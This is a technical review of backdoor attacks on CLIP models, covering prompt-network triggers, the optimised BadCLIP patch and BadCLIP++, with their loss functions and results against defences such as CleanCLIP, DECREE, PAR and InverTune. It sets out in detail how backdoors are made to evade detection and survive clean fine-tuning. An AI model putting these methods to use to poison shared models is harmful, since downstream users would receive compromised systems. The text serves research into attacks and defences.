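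An earlier section distinguished triggers that outweigh the picture from triggers that override it. Both act on the image's embedding. Here the embedding stays more or less intact, but the texts it is compared with change. This reading explains the separate groups on Bai and colleagues' map, the collapsed outputs and the failure of fixed prompts, which have no second set of texts to switch to. It assumes that the collapse is tight enough to treat the second set as constant, which Jindal and colleagues show in a plot without giving a number.

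### The backdoor stays in the attacker's network

Since both encoders are clean, the backdoor exists only while the customer uses the attacker's prompt network. Someone who discards it and writes "a photo of a dog" by hand is using the same CLIP that OpenAI released. Xiang and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. In ordinary zero-shot classification, CLIP labeled 9.73% of images with the trigger as the target, about the share that actually show the target. In ordinary image-text retrieval, the trigger succeeded 0.1% of the time.

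Backdoor triggers can also work in retrieval. When Bai and colleagues trained retrieval prompts on 3% of a captioned photo collection, their triggered image queries succeeded 98.3% of the time. Xiang and colleagues used different data, but a gap this large between the two results must come mainly from the presence of the attacker's prompts.

The zero-shot figure is also the control that an optimised trigger needs. Because the encoders are frozen, CLIP with hand-written prompts is exactly the untampered model. Its rate is 9.73%, compared with the 100% that Xiang and colleagues measured with the attacker's prompts, so practically all of the success on CIFAR-10 comes from the tampering. Noise of this strength can still affect a clean model. Jindal and colleagues ran a short search for universal noise within the same limit on an honestly trained prompt network for Caltech101, and for the easiest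 of 50 classes the noise worked on about a third of the images. Bai and colleagues' method produces noise for a different purpose, and that noise loses its effect without the network it was trained with.

Xiang and colleagues' audit also lists an exposure of 100% for a classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings alone, and they conclude that the backdoor carries over to systems that reuse those embeddings. But that classifier doesn't use the prompt network, and its image encoder is clean, so there is no obvious way for the backdoor to reach it. Their appendix uses "downstream classification" to describe the attack's own test with its prompts, which also gave 100%, so that result was probably entered in the wrong column. If the classifier's 100% is a separate measurement, it needs an explanation that the paper doesn't give.

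The attack's dependence on the prompts offers the customer limited protection, because the customer paid for those prompts and is unlikely to discard them. The attack also doesn't require a dishonest provider. In federated prompt learning, several organisations train shared prompts without pooling their photos. Each trains on its own data and sends only the updated prompt parameters to a central server, which combines them. *SABRE-FL* (2025) extends Bai and colleagues' attack to this setting and proposes a defence. In *ShadowFPT* (2026), a single malicious participant first fits a trigger to frozen CLIP, much as in the warm-up, and then adjusts it as the shared prompts change each round. The attacker sends the server prompt parameters like everyone else's and keeps the trigger on its own computer.

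## A patch optimised to resemble the target's text and images

The other attack named BadCLIP plants its backdoor in CLIP's encoders, so it works even when users write their own prompts. Liang and colleagues published it in 2024, two years before BadCLIP++. Its trigger is a 16 × 16 pixel patch, the same size as Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard, but the attacker optimises the pixels so that even an untampered CLIP gives patched photos embeddings somewhat similar to the target's. The attacker then fine-tunes OpenAI's model on data that includes patched photos and offers the result for download.

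Anyone who downloads the encoders can also inspect them for a backdoor or retrain them to remove it. By 2024, DECREE had been published for inspection and CleanCLIP for repair, and both worked well against older patches. Liang and colleagues designed their patch to evade both defences.

### How CleanCLIP repairs a model

A defender can try to remove a backdoor by training the suspect model on clean captioned photos, but this may barely help with CLIP's ordinary loss. When Bansal and colleagues tried it on a model they had poisoned with a noise patch, the attack success rate fell only from 99.94% to 99.8%. The clean photos contain no patches, so training on them doesn't directly counter the learned link between the patch and "banana".

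CleanCLIP adds a second loss, which compares photos with photos and captions with captions. The half for photos is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{r(x_i,\tilde{x}_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{r(x_i,\tilde{x}_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is a heavily altered copy of photo $x_i$ and $r$ is the cosine similarity between two image embeddings, as before. The loss is low when each photo's embedding is closer to its own altered copy than to the copies of other photos. Captions play no part in it, so Bansal and colleagues expected it to weaken a link that exists only between a patch and a caption.

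Used alone, the second loss cut the ASR to 0.9%, but clean accuracy also fell from 19.06% to 13.05%, because the model was losing the match between photos and captions. The two losses together gave an ASR of 10.46% and an accuracy of 18.10%. On OpenAI's far more accurate model, which Bansal and colleagues had poisoned by fine-tuning, CleanCLIP lowered the ASR from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. (Clean data is essential. When they used the same two losses to train a model on the poisoned data in the first place, the ASR still reached 90.72%.)

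### How DECREE looks for a backdoor

Many inspection methods for ordinary classifiers test each class as a possible target. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, looked for a sign of tampering in the image embeddings alone. Adding the trigger to random photos raised the average similarity between them from 0.24 to 0.99 in a small encoder with a backdoor, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder.

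Their method, DECREE, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the embeddings of different photos nearly identical:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r\big(B(x_i,(m,p)),\,B(x_j,(m,p))\big)>0.99$$

The mask $m$ and the pattern $p$ work as in Nguyen and Tran's attack, with the pattern replacing the photo wherever the mask is 1. The quantity $\|m\|_1$ is the area of the pattern, counting a half-transparent pixel as half. DECREE's score is this area as a share of the whole image, and a score below 0.1 counts as a sign of a backdoor. The reasoning is that it takes a large pattern to make all photos look alike to a clean encoder, while a small one is enough if the encoder has a backdoor.

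Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders with text as the target. Feng and colleagues explain that a text target consists of several captions, so the triggered images cluster less tightly than they would around a single target image.

DECREE was built to detect attacks that use a fixed, universal trigger. Liang and colleagues' patch is such a trigger, so if it evades detection, the reason is not that the attack is outside DECREE's scope.

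### Banana captions and banana photos

Liang and colleagues wanted to plant the backdoor while changing the model's parameters as little as possible, which they expected would make it harder to detect. They also wanted the poisoned examples to resemble the clean data that a defender would later use for repair, so that the repair would have less to correct. The attacker can't see that data, but a defender who wants to keep the model accurate will probably choose something similar to the original training data. Real banana photos and captions can therefore stand in for the repair data.

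Each aim has its own loss. The first pulls patched photos towards banana captions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\delta)=-\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s_0(B(x_i,\delta),\,t_i^{*})/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_0(B(x_i,\delta),\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $x_i$ is a photo of something other than bananas, $t_i^{*}$ is a real caption about bananas, and the $t_j$ are the captions it competes with. The subscript in $s_0$ means that the similarities come from the untampered CLIP. This is half of CLIP's own loss, optimised only over the patch.

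The logarithm helps make the patch universal. A photo whose banana caption already has a share of 99% adds only 0.01 to the loss, while one with a share of 1% adds 4.6. The search can therefore reduce the loss most by improving the patch on photos where it still fails.

The second loss works with photos instead of captions. Write $D_{\text{banana}}$ for the total distance between the embeddings of patched photos and those of real banana photos, and $D_{\text{own}}$ for the total distance between patched photos and the same photos without the patch:

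$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}(\delta)=\max\left(0,\;D_{\text{banana}}-D_{\text{own}}+\eta\right)$$

This is a triplet loss, which compares the patched photo with an example it should be close to and an example it should be far from. The margin $\eta$ sets how much closer the patched photo must be to the bananas than to the second example before the loss reaches zero.

Take a single photo of a dog and a margin of 1. If the patched dog is at a distance of 0.9 from a banana photo and 0.3 from the original dog, the loss is 0.9 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.6. If a better patch changes these distances to 0.4 and 1.5, the sum is −0.1 and the loss is zero. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of both losses:

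$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}(\delta)$$

An ordinary backdoor can work without satisfying the second loss. In one of Bansal and colleagues' poisoned models, the triggered photos matched captions about bananas, the target class, but were not close to real photos of bananas. The banana photos lay among the other clean photos, at an average distance of 1.5 from the triggered ones, which on the paper's scale is a cosine similarity of only 0.25.

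The image loss seems to achieve its aim only partly. *InverTune* (Sun, Li et al., 2025) repeated the attack with "mushroom" as the target and plotted the image embeddings. The patched photos formed a cluster separate from the real mushroom photos. Such plots can distort distances, but the two groups would have overlapped if the loss had fully succeeded.

### Patch first, model second

Liang and colleagues write the whole attack as a "min-min" problem, in which both the patch and the model's parameters $\theta$ should make the loss small:

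$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\delta,\theta)$$

Unlike Bai and colleagues, who train a trigger and a prompt network jointly, Liang and colleagues first optimise the patch, with the help of the image loss, while CLIP's parameters stay frozen. They then add the finished patch to 1,500 of 500,000 captioned photos, give those 1,500 photos real banana captions, and fine-tune CLIP on the whole set with its ordinary loss, without updating the patch as the model changes.

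Solving the problem in stages doesn't guarantee the best combination of patch and model, because a different patch might work better once the parameters have changed. But the order suits the first aim. Liang and colleagues' ideal is a "natural backdoor", a patch that misleads the original model without any tampering, and the closer the first stage comes to this, the less the second stage has to change. The formula has no penalty for moving $\theta$, so it doesn't favour small changes on its own, and a model that is free to change can learn to respond to an arbitrary checkerboard.

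The second stage is ordinary CLIP training, so Liang and colleagues argue that an attacker could also release the poisoned data and let victims train on it. Their main experiments start from the same OpenAI model they used to optimise the patch, and so don't show how well the attack would work on a model trained from scratch.

The attacker also chooses which photos to patch. A third are photos for which CLIP already ranked "banana" second, a third are very unlike bananas, and a third are random. This mixture raised the ASR after repair with CleanCLIP only slightly, from 87.56% to 89.60%.

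### Results against the two defences

Liang and colleagues repaired each poisoned model with 100,000 clean pairs. These are the zero-shot success rates on ImageNet:

| Attack | Before repair | After ordinary fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch (BadNets) | 96.34% | 64.52% | 17.13% |
| Noise blended over the photo | 97.69% | 57.85% | 18.43% |
| TrojanVQA | 98.21% | 84.50% | 44.30% |
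| Liang and colleagues' patch | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |

TrojanVQA is an earlier attack on models that answer questions about images. Before repair, the new patch is hardly better than an ordinary one, so nearly all of its advantage appears after repair. Repair lowered the model's clean accuracy from 58.60% to 53.98%, and the other models lost about as much. Repairing with captions from a different collection made little difference, leaving an attack success rate of 87.21%.

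The patch also weakens a defence that filters the training data. A defender can run suspect pairs through a clean CLIP and discard those whose photo and caption don't match. The text loss raises the similarity between photo and caption, so the poisoned pairs look less mismatched. After Liang and colleagues removed the 2,000 most suspicious pairs and trained on the rest, their patch had an ASR of 89.03%, compared with 70.01% for the ordinary patch.

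DECREE flags a model as backdoored if it scores below 0.1. The model poisoned with this patch scored 0.136, so DECREE would have missed it. Models poisoned with Carlini and Terzis's attack and TrojanVQA scored 0.054 and 0.017, and the clean model scored 0.167. A threshold of 0.15 would have separated the patch-poisoned model from the clean one, but one clean score isn't enough to tell how many other clean models that threshold would wrongly flag.

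The score also shows that DECREE didn't find the real trigger. The patch covers 0.5% of the photo, which would give a score of about 0.005, while the pattern DECREE found was equivalent to 13.6% of the photo. Either the search got stuck or the real patch doesn't meet the 0.99 similarity requirement. The second is quite possible, because triggered photos in Carlini and Terzis's model had an average similarity of only 0.78. Measuring how similar Liang and colleagues' patched photos are to one another would show which explanation is right.

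Feng and colleagues tried to evade DECREE themselves by training a small encoder to keep triggered images apart. They reached a score of 0.14, but the ASR on a later task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, and they concluded that it was difficult to both evade detection and keep a high ASR. Liang and colleagues reached almost the same score with an ASR of nearly 99%. The models and tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the trade-off is evidently less strict than the first experiment suggested.

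### How much of the argument is derivation

Liang and colleagues present their two aims as consequences of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities in the light of new data. They treat the parameters $\theta$ as uncertain, with a starting probability $P(\theta)$ that comes from the pretrained model. Updating on the poisoned data $D_1$ and then on the clean repair data $D_2$ gives

$$P(\theta\mid D_1,D_2)\;\propto\;P(D_2\mid\theta,D_1)\,P(D_1\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

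The rule is applied correctly so far. To connect it with training, they define the probability of the data as the product of the softmax shares in CLIP's loss, so that fine-tuning on the data means raising its probability. This definition is reasonable, but the product assumes that the pairs are independent, and they are not, because each share depends on the other captions in the batch.

Next they suppose that repair succeeds completely, so that the left side returns to $P(\theta)$. This is a description of what the defender wants and doesn't follow from anything before it. If it holds, the other two factors have to cancel:

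$$\log P(D_2\mid\theta,D_1)+\log P(D_1\mid\theta)=\text{constant}$$

If the poisoned data made some parameters more probable, repair with clean data must make them less probable by the same factor. In this sense the clean data has to contradict the poisoned data, and an attacker benefits from making the contradiction smaller.

Extending this argument to banana-like patches is heuristic. The repair data contains no patched photos, so whether it contradicts the patch's association with bananas depends on how the network generalises from real bananas to patched dogs, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine. The intuition is still plausible, because if the patch relies on the same features as real bananas, the model can't easily lose its response to the patch without getting worse at recognising bananas, and clean banana photos would keep reinforcing those features.

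The argument for small parameter changes is weaker. Liang and colleagues assume that detection relies on a large difference between the poisoned and original models, but DECREE uses only embeddings and has no original model for comparison. Small parameter changes can also have large effects on particular inputs. The main text does not report how much the parameters changed.

Removing parts of the attack gives better evidence. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 74.47% with only the text loss, 65.24% with only the image loss, and 87.56% with both. All three versions had an ASR above 97% before repair. Both losses therefore help the backdoor survive, but the text loss, which was meant to avoid detection, contributes more than the image loss, which was meant to resist repair, so the experiment supports the patch design better than the reasons for it.

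Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. The first stage searches for a universal adversarial patch, so the finished patch may already work on some photos in a clean CLIP. Even restoring the original model exactly would not remove that effect. Liang and colleagues' table gives no success rate for the clean model, so the surviving backdoor's share of the 89.60% is unknown.

### Later repairs

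Liang and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their March 2024 preprint that the attack made existing defences "virtually ineffective". The abstract of the conference version omits the phrase, and later work has overturned the claim.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, repaired the model that Liang and colleagues had poisoned. Their method, PAR, pushes the embeddings of clean photos and captions away from where the poisoned model put them, up to a set distance, while CLIP's ordinary loss keeps photos and captions matched. PAR works without guessing what the trigger looks like. InverTune first reconstructs a pattern that acts like the trigger, then retrains the neurons that respond to this pattern until they behave as they do on clean photos.

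The table compares the ASR of Liang and colleagues' attack in three sets of experiments, all on CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

| Experiment | Target | Before repair | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | banana | 98.81% | 89.60% | – | – |
| Singh and colleagues | banana | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% | – |
| Sun and colleagues | banana | 98.16% | 74.85% | 17.65% | 1.14% |
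| Sun and colleagues | mushroom | 98.36% | 75.17% | 17.78% | 0.49% |

In Sun and colleagues' tests, *CleanerCLIP* (2024), another fine-tuning method, also brought the ASR down to about 20%.

CleanCLIP alone left between 40% and 90% of the attack in place. The details of the fine-tuning probably matter a great deal, because neither the amount of clean data nor the accuracy of the repaired models explains the difference. Singh and colleagues used 250,000 pairs, more than Liang and colleagues, but Sun and colleagues seem to have used about 500,000 and got a much worse result. The repaired models were all between 53% and 54% accurate. The 89.60% figure is therefore better read as the result of one repair than as a property of the patch.

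Singh and colleagues also found that a patch doesn't need to resemble the target to survive CleanCLIP. They replaced the usual random noise in a BadNets patch with coloured stripes, without optimising anything. CleanCLIP reduced the ASR of the noise patch to 14.5% but that of the striped patch only to 62.3%, which is higher than the 40.1% for Liang and colleagues' model. With a different image encoder, ViT-B/32, the striped patch kept 86.8% and the optimised one 19.6%. (Singh and colleagues poisoned a slightly larger share of the data for their stripes, 0.5% instead of 0.3%.)

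They suspect that CleanCLIP works well on noise because the altered copies it trains on contain similar distortions. Consistent with this, CleanCLIP removed a backdoor triggered by stripes blended over the whole photo once they added stripes to the alterations, but it still failed on a text watermark. An ordinary noise patch is therefore easy for CleanCLIP to remove, so the gap between 17.13% and 89.60% probably overstates what the optimisation achieved.

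PAR is not dependable either. On ViT-B/32, it left an ASR of 18.2% in Singh and colleagues' experiments but 76.37% in Sun and colleagues'. InverTune was much more consistent, leaving at most 1.51% across four targets and four image encoders. But its developers knew about this attack when they designed InverTune, just as Liang and colleagues knew about CleanCLIP when they designed the attack. These tests don't include a patch designed to resist InverTune.

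## A trigger designed to survive later fine-tuning

Liang and colleagues published BadCLIP++ in February 2026 as the successor to their 2024 patch attack. It is meant to keep working after a user trains the model further on clean data. It follows the same basic plan, with the same 16 × 16 patch, 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, and target "banana".

Before any repair, the patch had an ASR of 99.99% on ImageNet. The poisoned model's clean accuracy was 58.92%, compared with 59.69% for the untampered one. The 2024 attack had already reached an ASR of 98.81%, so there was almost no room for improvement on this test. The 11.4-point lead claimed in the abstract seems to come from the linear-probe test, where the two attacks scored 87.43% and 76.00%. The attack is new in its captions, the shape of its triggered cluster and its behaviour under repair.

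### A patch like a QR code, and captions that still fit the photo

The patch is a pattern of black and white squares in the style of a QR code, and the attacker optimises which squares are black. Liang and colleagues chose this style because people are used to seeing QR codes on posters and packaging, and because black and white survive printing better than colours. Their abstract places the patterns next to "task-relevant regions", but the method pastes the patch at a random position. The abstract also calls the patterns "imperceptible", but "inconspicuous" would be more accurate because the patch covers the pixels beneath it.

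BadCLIP++ also changes how captions are altered. It inserts a phrase about the target at a random point in the original caption, rather than replacing the whole caption with one about bananas, so the text fits the photo better. For example, "A dog runs along the beach" might become "A dog runs a ripe banana along the beach". This is poor English, but most of it still describes the photo.

When Liang and colleagues added blending alone to the 2024 attack, its ASR fell from 98.81% to 63.22%. Bansal and colleagues had also found their patch somewhat less effective when the captions already matched the photos, because the model then relies less on the patch to learn the pairing.

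To win back the loss, the attacker chooses which captions to alter. Write $\hat{t}_i$ for caption $i$ with the banana phrase inserted, and $\bar{w}$ for the average text embedding of real banana captions. The aim is to find a set $S$ of $K$ captions that minimises

$$\left\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in S}g(\hat{t}_i)-\bar{w}\right\|$$

The formula depends on the set's average, so two captions that miss the target in opposite directions can cancel each other out. Checking every possible set is infeasible, so the attack adds one caption at a time, always the one that brings the average closest to $\bar{w}$. With the other parts of the attack held fixed, this gave an ASR of 98.92%, compared with 94.52% for the individually closest captions and 91.82% for random ones.

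The selection also makes the blended captions more like ordinary banana captions. By Liang and colleagues' measure, randomly chosen blended captions were 0.44 from the banana captions, the selected ones 0.11, and the ordinary banana captions used in the 2024 attack 0.07. The selected captions were only slightly harder to catch with a filter that uses a language model to look for mismatches, which flagged 58% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 64% for the 2024 attack.

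### Gathering the triggered photos around the target

Liang and colleagues argue that the triplet loss in their 2024 attack depends too much on which photos it happens to compare and does not constrain the overall shape of the triggered group. BadCLIP++ replaces it with two losses that apply to the group as a whole.

Let $v_i$ be the embedding that the untampered CLIP gives to patched photo $i$, and let $\mu$ be the average of all $n$ of them. The first loss tightens the cluster:

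$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v_i-\mu\|^2$$

For embeddings of length one, this equals $1-\|\mu\|^2$. It would be about 0.22 in Carlini and Terzis's poisoned model, where triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78. It reaches zero only when the patch overrides the image completely, so that every triggered image has the same embedding.

A tight cluster could sit anywhere, so the second loss moves its centre towards $b$, the average embedding of real banana photos:

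$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}}=\max\left(0,\;\|\mu-b\|^2-\epsilon\right)$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ lets the search stop once the centre is close enough. A third term, simplified from the 2024 attack, raises the similarity between patched photos and banana captions.

Liang and colleagues prove that the first loss shrinks the cluster to a point, but the proof assumes that the search can move each embedding freely. In practice, the attacker can only recolour the squares of one small patch, which moves all the embeddings together in a way determined by CLIP. They also prove that the centre ends up near $b$, but that proof assumes that the second loss can be brought close to zero, which is most of what needs to be proved.

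In one test of a model trained with the full attack, Liang and colleagues measured how close each image's embedding lay to the centre of the triggered cluster. They set a distance threshold that at most one clean image in 10,000 would pass, and 98.54% of triggered images passed it. After repair with CleanCLIP, 97.12% still passed, using the same centre and threshold. The cluster is thus well separated from ordinary photos, and the repair hardly moved it.

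### Two penalties on training

Up to this point the attacker needs control only of the data. An attacker who also runs the training can add two penalties to CLIP's loss. The first keeps each patched photo close to its blended caption:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left[1-s(B(x_i,\delta),\hat{t}_i)\right]$$

The second is elastic weight consolidation, a method that other researchers developed to stop networks from forgetting old tasks:

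$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}=\sum_n F_n\,(\theta_n-\theta_{0,n})^2$$

Here $\theta_{0,n}$ is the original value of parameter $n$, and $F_n$ estimates how much the model's ordinary abilities depend on it. Moving an important parameter ($F_n=10$) by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving an unimportant one ($F_n=0.1$) by 1. The attacker can therefore plant the backdoor mostly in parameters that clean accuracy doesn't depend on.

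The next table adds the parts of the attack one at a time and gives the ASR at each stage.

| Version | Before repair | After ordinary fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |
| with blended captions | 63.22% | 51.37% | 23.95% |
| and centring | 84.30% | 81.83% | 55.08% |
| and cluster tightening | 91.82% | 89.61% | 66.23% |
| and chosen captions | 98.92% | 93.41% | 81.13% |
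| and the matching penalty | 99.99% | 97.34% | 99.98% |
| and weight consolidation | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

Both cluster losses clearly help. The QR pattern has no separate row, so its share of the gain is unknown. Without the penalties, BadCLIP++ does worse after CleanCLIP than the attack it replaces (81.13% against 89.60%). An attacker who can only poison data therefore gets less suspicious captions but a backdoor that is easier to remove with CleanCLIP. Most of the persistence comes from the matching penalty, which only someone who trains the model can use.

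This matching penalty may work so well because it keeps raising the similarity until it reaches 1. CLIP's ordinary loss has little further effect once the right caption has almost all of the softmax share, which can happen at a modest similarity, like the 0.28 of the dog photo in the first section. The penalty could therefore give triggered photos a far larger lead than classification requires, and a repair would have to remove all of it. Liang and colleagues don't report the size of the lead, and they explain the penalty's success differently.

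### Why a clean update might leave the backdoor alone

Their explanation concerns gradients, here with respect to the model's parameters and not the image's colours. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss. Write $g_c$ for the gradient of CLIP's loss on clean data, and $g_b$ for the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered photos match the target. A clean update of step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_c$ and changes the backdoor loss by

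$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\;\leq\;-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c+\frac{1}{2}H\eta^2\|g_c\|^2$$

where $H$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the backdoor loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes along the way. For small steps the first term dominates, because the second shrinks with the square of $\eta$. If $g_b\cdot g_c$ is positive, a small enough clean step lowers the backdoor loss too. The user then strengthens the backdoor slightly while trying to improve the model.

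So the sign of that product decides the matter, and this is where the cluster comes in. Let $n$ now stand for the average embedding of clean photos that don't show bananas. Liang and colleagues suppose that clean training pushes embeddings along $u=b-n$, away from other things and towards bananas, and that backdoor training pushes along $\mu-n$. If $e=\mu-b$ is the distance and direction by which the triggered cluster misses the bananas, the second push equals $u+e$, and

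$$u\cdot(u+e)=\|u\|^2+u\cdot e\;\geq\;\|u\|\left(\|u\|-\|e\|\right)$$

Suppose the banana photos lie 0.5 from the others and the cluster lies 0.2 from the banana photos. The product is then at least 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15, so the two pushes don't oppose each other. If the cluster were 0.7 from the banana photos, the product could be as low as −0.1.

Fine-tuning changes parameters, however, and the embeddings only follow. They may respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Let $\kappa$ measure how uneven the response is, with 1 meaning perfectly even. The theorem then requires

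$$\|u\|>\kappa\,\|e\|$$

With $\kappa=10$, the cluster in the example would have to lie within 0.05 of the banana photos. Liang and colleagues give no estimate of $\kappa$ for CLIP.

The whole argument rests on several assumptions:

- the triggered cluster is close enough to the target for the inequality above;
- the encoders are smooth, with limited curvature, and no direction in embedding space is entirely unresponsive;
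- the clean update is short, and the model stays in a region where patched photos closely match their captions.

Liang and colleagues write that the two training penalties enforce the last condition in practice. But the penalties apply only during the attacker's training, so the user's later fine-tuning may take long steps or move far from the attacker's solution.

The proof also has a gap, because the pushes $u$ and $u+e$, which the paper calls "surrogate gradients", only loosely resemble the true gradients. The gradient of CLIP's loss, averaged over a clean batch, reflects dogs, bridges and weddings far more than bananas.

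The proof also assumes that clean and triggered photos respond to a parameter change in the same way. The network can give a patched photo of a dog and a clean photo of a banana the same embedding but compute it through different parts, so an update that moves one embedding may leave the other in place or push it back. The theorem therefore shows only that the stand-ins for the gradients agree when the cluster is close to the target, not that CLIP's actual gradients do.

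Even taken at face value, the theorem covers only one small step of fine-tuning. The CleanCLIP repair in these experiments took about 15,600 steps (ten passes through 100,000 pairs in batches of 64), and the theorem's conditions would have to hold at each one. CleanCLIP also adds a second loss that the theorem doesn't cover. And the bound concerns the average backdoor loss, which can fall even as some photos stop being classified as the target. The paper's abstract describes a "non-increasing upper bound on attack success rates", which would help defenders. On the paper's listing page, Liang and colleagues' abstract instead applies the bound to the "degradation" of attack success, which is closer to what they mean.

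### The measured gradients are nearly perpendicular

Liang and colleagues also measured the angle between clean and backdoor gradients, but only in cases where the cluster was tight and near the target. For BadCLIP++, the average cosine was 0.035, an angle of 88 degrees, and the cosine was positive in 75% of batches. After clean fine-tuning, the average was 0.045, with 92.2% positive. For the 2024 attack, the average was almost zero, with about 40% positive.

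The difference between the attacks is in the predicted direction but small. A quarter of the batches still opposed the backdoor, which Liang and colleagues attribute to classes that the model separates poorly. The printed figures are also inconsistent. If 92.2% of the values are positive, the lower quartile (the value that a quarter of them fall below) must be positive too, but the table gives it as −0.043.

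A cosine this small leaves little room for the curvature term. Liang and colleagues estimate the largest curvature of the backdoor loss at 160,000, about half the figure for the 2024 attack. If the two gradients are equally long, the bound guarantees no harm to the backdoor only for step sizes below

$$\eta<\frac{2\times 0.035}{160{,}000}\approx 0.0000004$$

The repairs used a nominal learning rate ten times as high. The comparison is rough, because the repair's optimiser rescales its steps and the curvature along a typical step may be far below the maximum. Still, the backdoor survived CleanCLIP almost intact, which is well beyond what the theorem could guarantee. The measurements are more consistent with clean training barely affecting the backdoor than with clean training reinforcing it.

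The general idea has better support from work on language models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) chose a trigger's words to align the clean and backdoor gradients. The cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.60 for their trigger and 0.20 for an unoptimised one. Both triggers initially had an ASR of 100%. After fine-tuning on clean data from the same sentiment task, the optimised trigger's ASR was still 100%, while the other's had fallen to 70%.

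This is a single comparison between two triggers. Cui and colleagues also measured the cosine at the last layer's embeddings, so their 0.60 isn't directly comparable with the 0.035 for CLIP. Their theory gives a similar bound, in which alignment helps the attacker and a term that grows with the square of the update's size works against it. This bound, too, gives the attacker assurance only when the update is small.

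### Repair, and a claim about nineteen defences

The two attacks differed most clearly under CleanerCLIP, a fine-tuning repair that adds altered captions to CleanCLIP's training. For a sample of clean pairs, it strips the caption to its core ("dog chases ball") and makes a false version by swapping a noun, verb or adjective ("dog chases lamp"). The model must match the photo with the true version and reject the false one. These constant small changes of meaning are intended to break the link between the patch and the target's text.

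These are the ASRs that Liang and colleagues report after four repairs. TSC is a method that retrains the model in two stages.

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack | 92.50% | 89.60% | 1.61% | 96.57% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.32% | 99.99% |

The contrast under CleanerCLIP is striking, but the test may not show the repair at its best. *CleanerCLIP* reports an ASR of 17.85% for the 2024 attack, and Sun and colleagues got about 20%, so the 1.61% is much lower than either. For an ordinary BadNets patch, the ASR is higher here than in the original paper, at 38.77% compared with 0.45%.

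Against the 2024 attack, the original repair used 500,000 clean pairs and altered 3,000 captions per round, after tests showed that this attack required altering 2,000 to 3,000. The BadCLIP++ experiments ran the repair with only 100,000 pairs and 200 altered captions. Siyuan Liang is an author of both papers, so a misunderstanding of the method is a less likely explanation for the differences. An obvious next test is whether the full-strength repair would also leave BadCLIP++ at 96%.

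The 96.32% also contradicts the abstract, which states that the ASR "remains above 99.90%" across nineteen defences. Eleven of the nineteen are detectors or data filters, for which the paper reports detection scores but no ASR after the defence. Among the other eight, the ASR is above 99.90% for ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP, TSC, and ABL, which retrains after singling out suspicious pairs. It is lower for CleanerCLIP (96.32%), UBT (98.67%), RoCLIP (97.05%) and SafeCLIP (0.37%).

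SafeCLIP, which trains on the poisoned data but matches photos with captions only for pairs it considers safe, nearly eliminated the backdoor. But it left clean accuracy at 15.21%, and reduced even an unpoisoned model's to 20.94%, so as tested it isn't a usable repair. The abstract's count of nineteen still includes it. The abstract's other figure, a loss of clean accuracy below 0.8%, describes the attack before any defence. After the four repairs in the table, clean accuracy was between 53% and 56%.

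The best evidence for the new design comes from tests against UBT, a defense that looks for poisoned pairs by the similarity between photo and caption, then trains the model to forget them. UBT cut the success rate of the 2024 attack to 0.02% and that of almost every other attack to nearly zero, but BadCLIP++ still succeeded 98.67% of the time, as one would expect if its blended captions hide the poisoned pairs from a similarity search.

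The nineteen do not include PAR or InverTune, the stronger repairs from the previous section, or the method in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*. That method trains only 0.27% of CLIP's parameters on a few labelled images and pushes the features in CLIP's deeper layers away from their old values. It lowered the ASR of earlier attacks on ImageNet from 89.70% to 2.76%. PAR and this method are both designed to move embeddings, so an argument about small steps down CLIP's own loss does not apply to them.

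A defender can also clean the image instead of changing the model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, cover one region of an image at a time, measure how far the image's embedding moves, and then paint over the suspicious regions. They report an ASR as low as 1.05%. Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't help the attacker against this defense. Tightening the cluster may even hurt the attack, since covering a patch that controls the whole embedding should move the embedding a long way.

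### The patch as a printed sticker

Liang and colleagues also printed the triggers as stickers and put them on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit, cabbage, dishes and food packages. They photographed the objects with two phones, varying the angle, distance and lighting, and sometimes bent the sticker or partly covered it. They used the digitally trained models without adjusting them.

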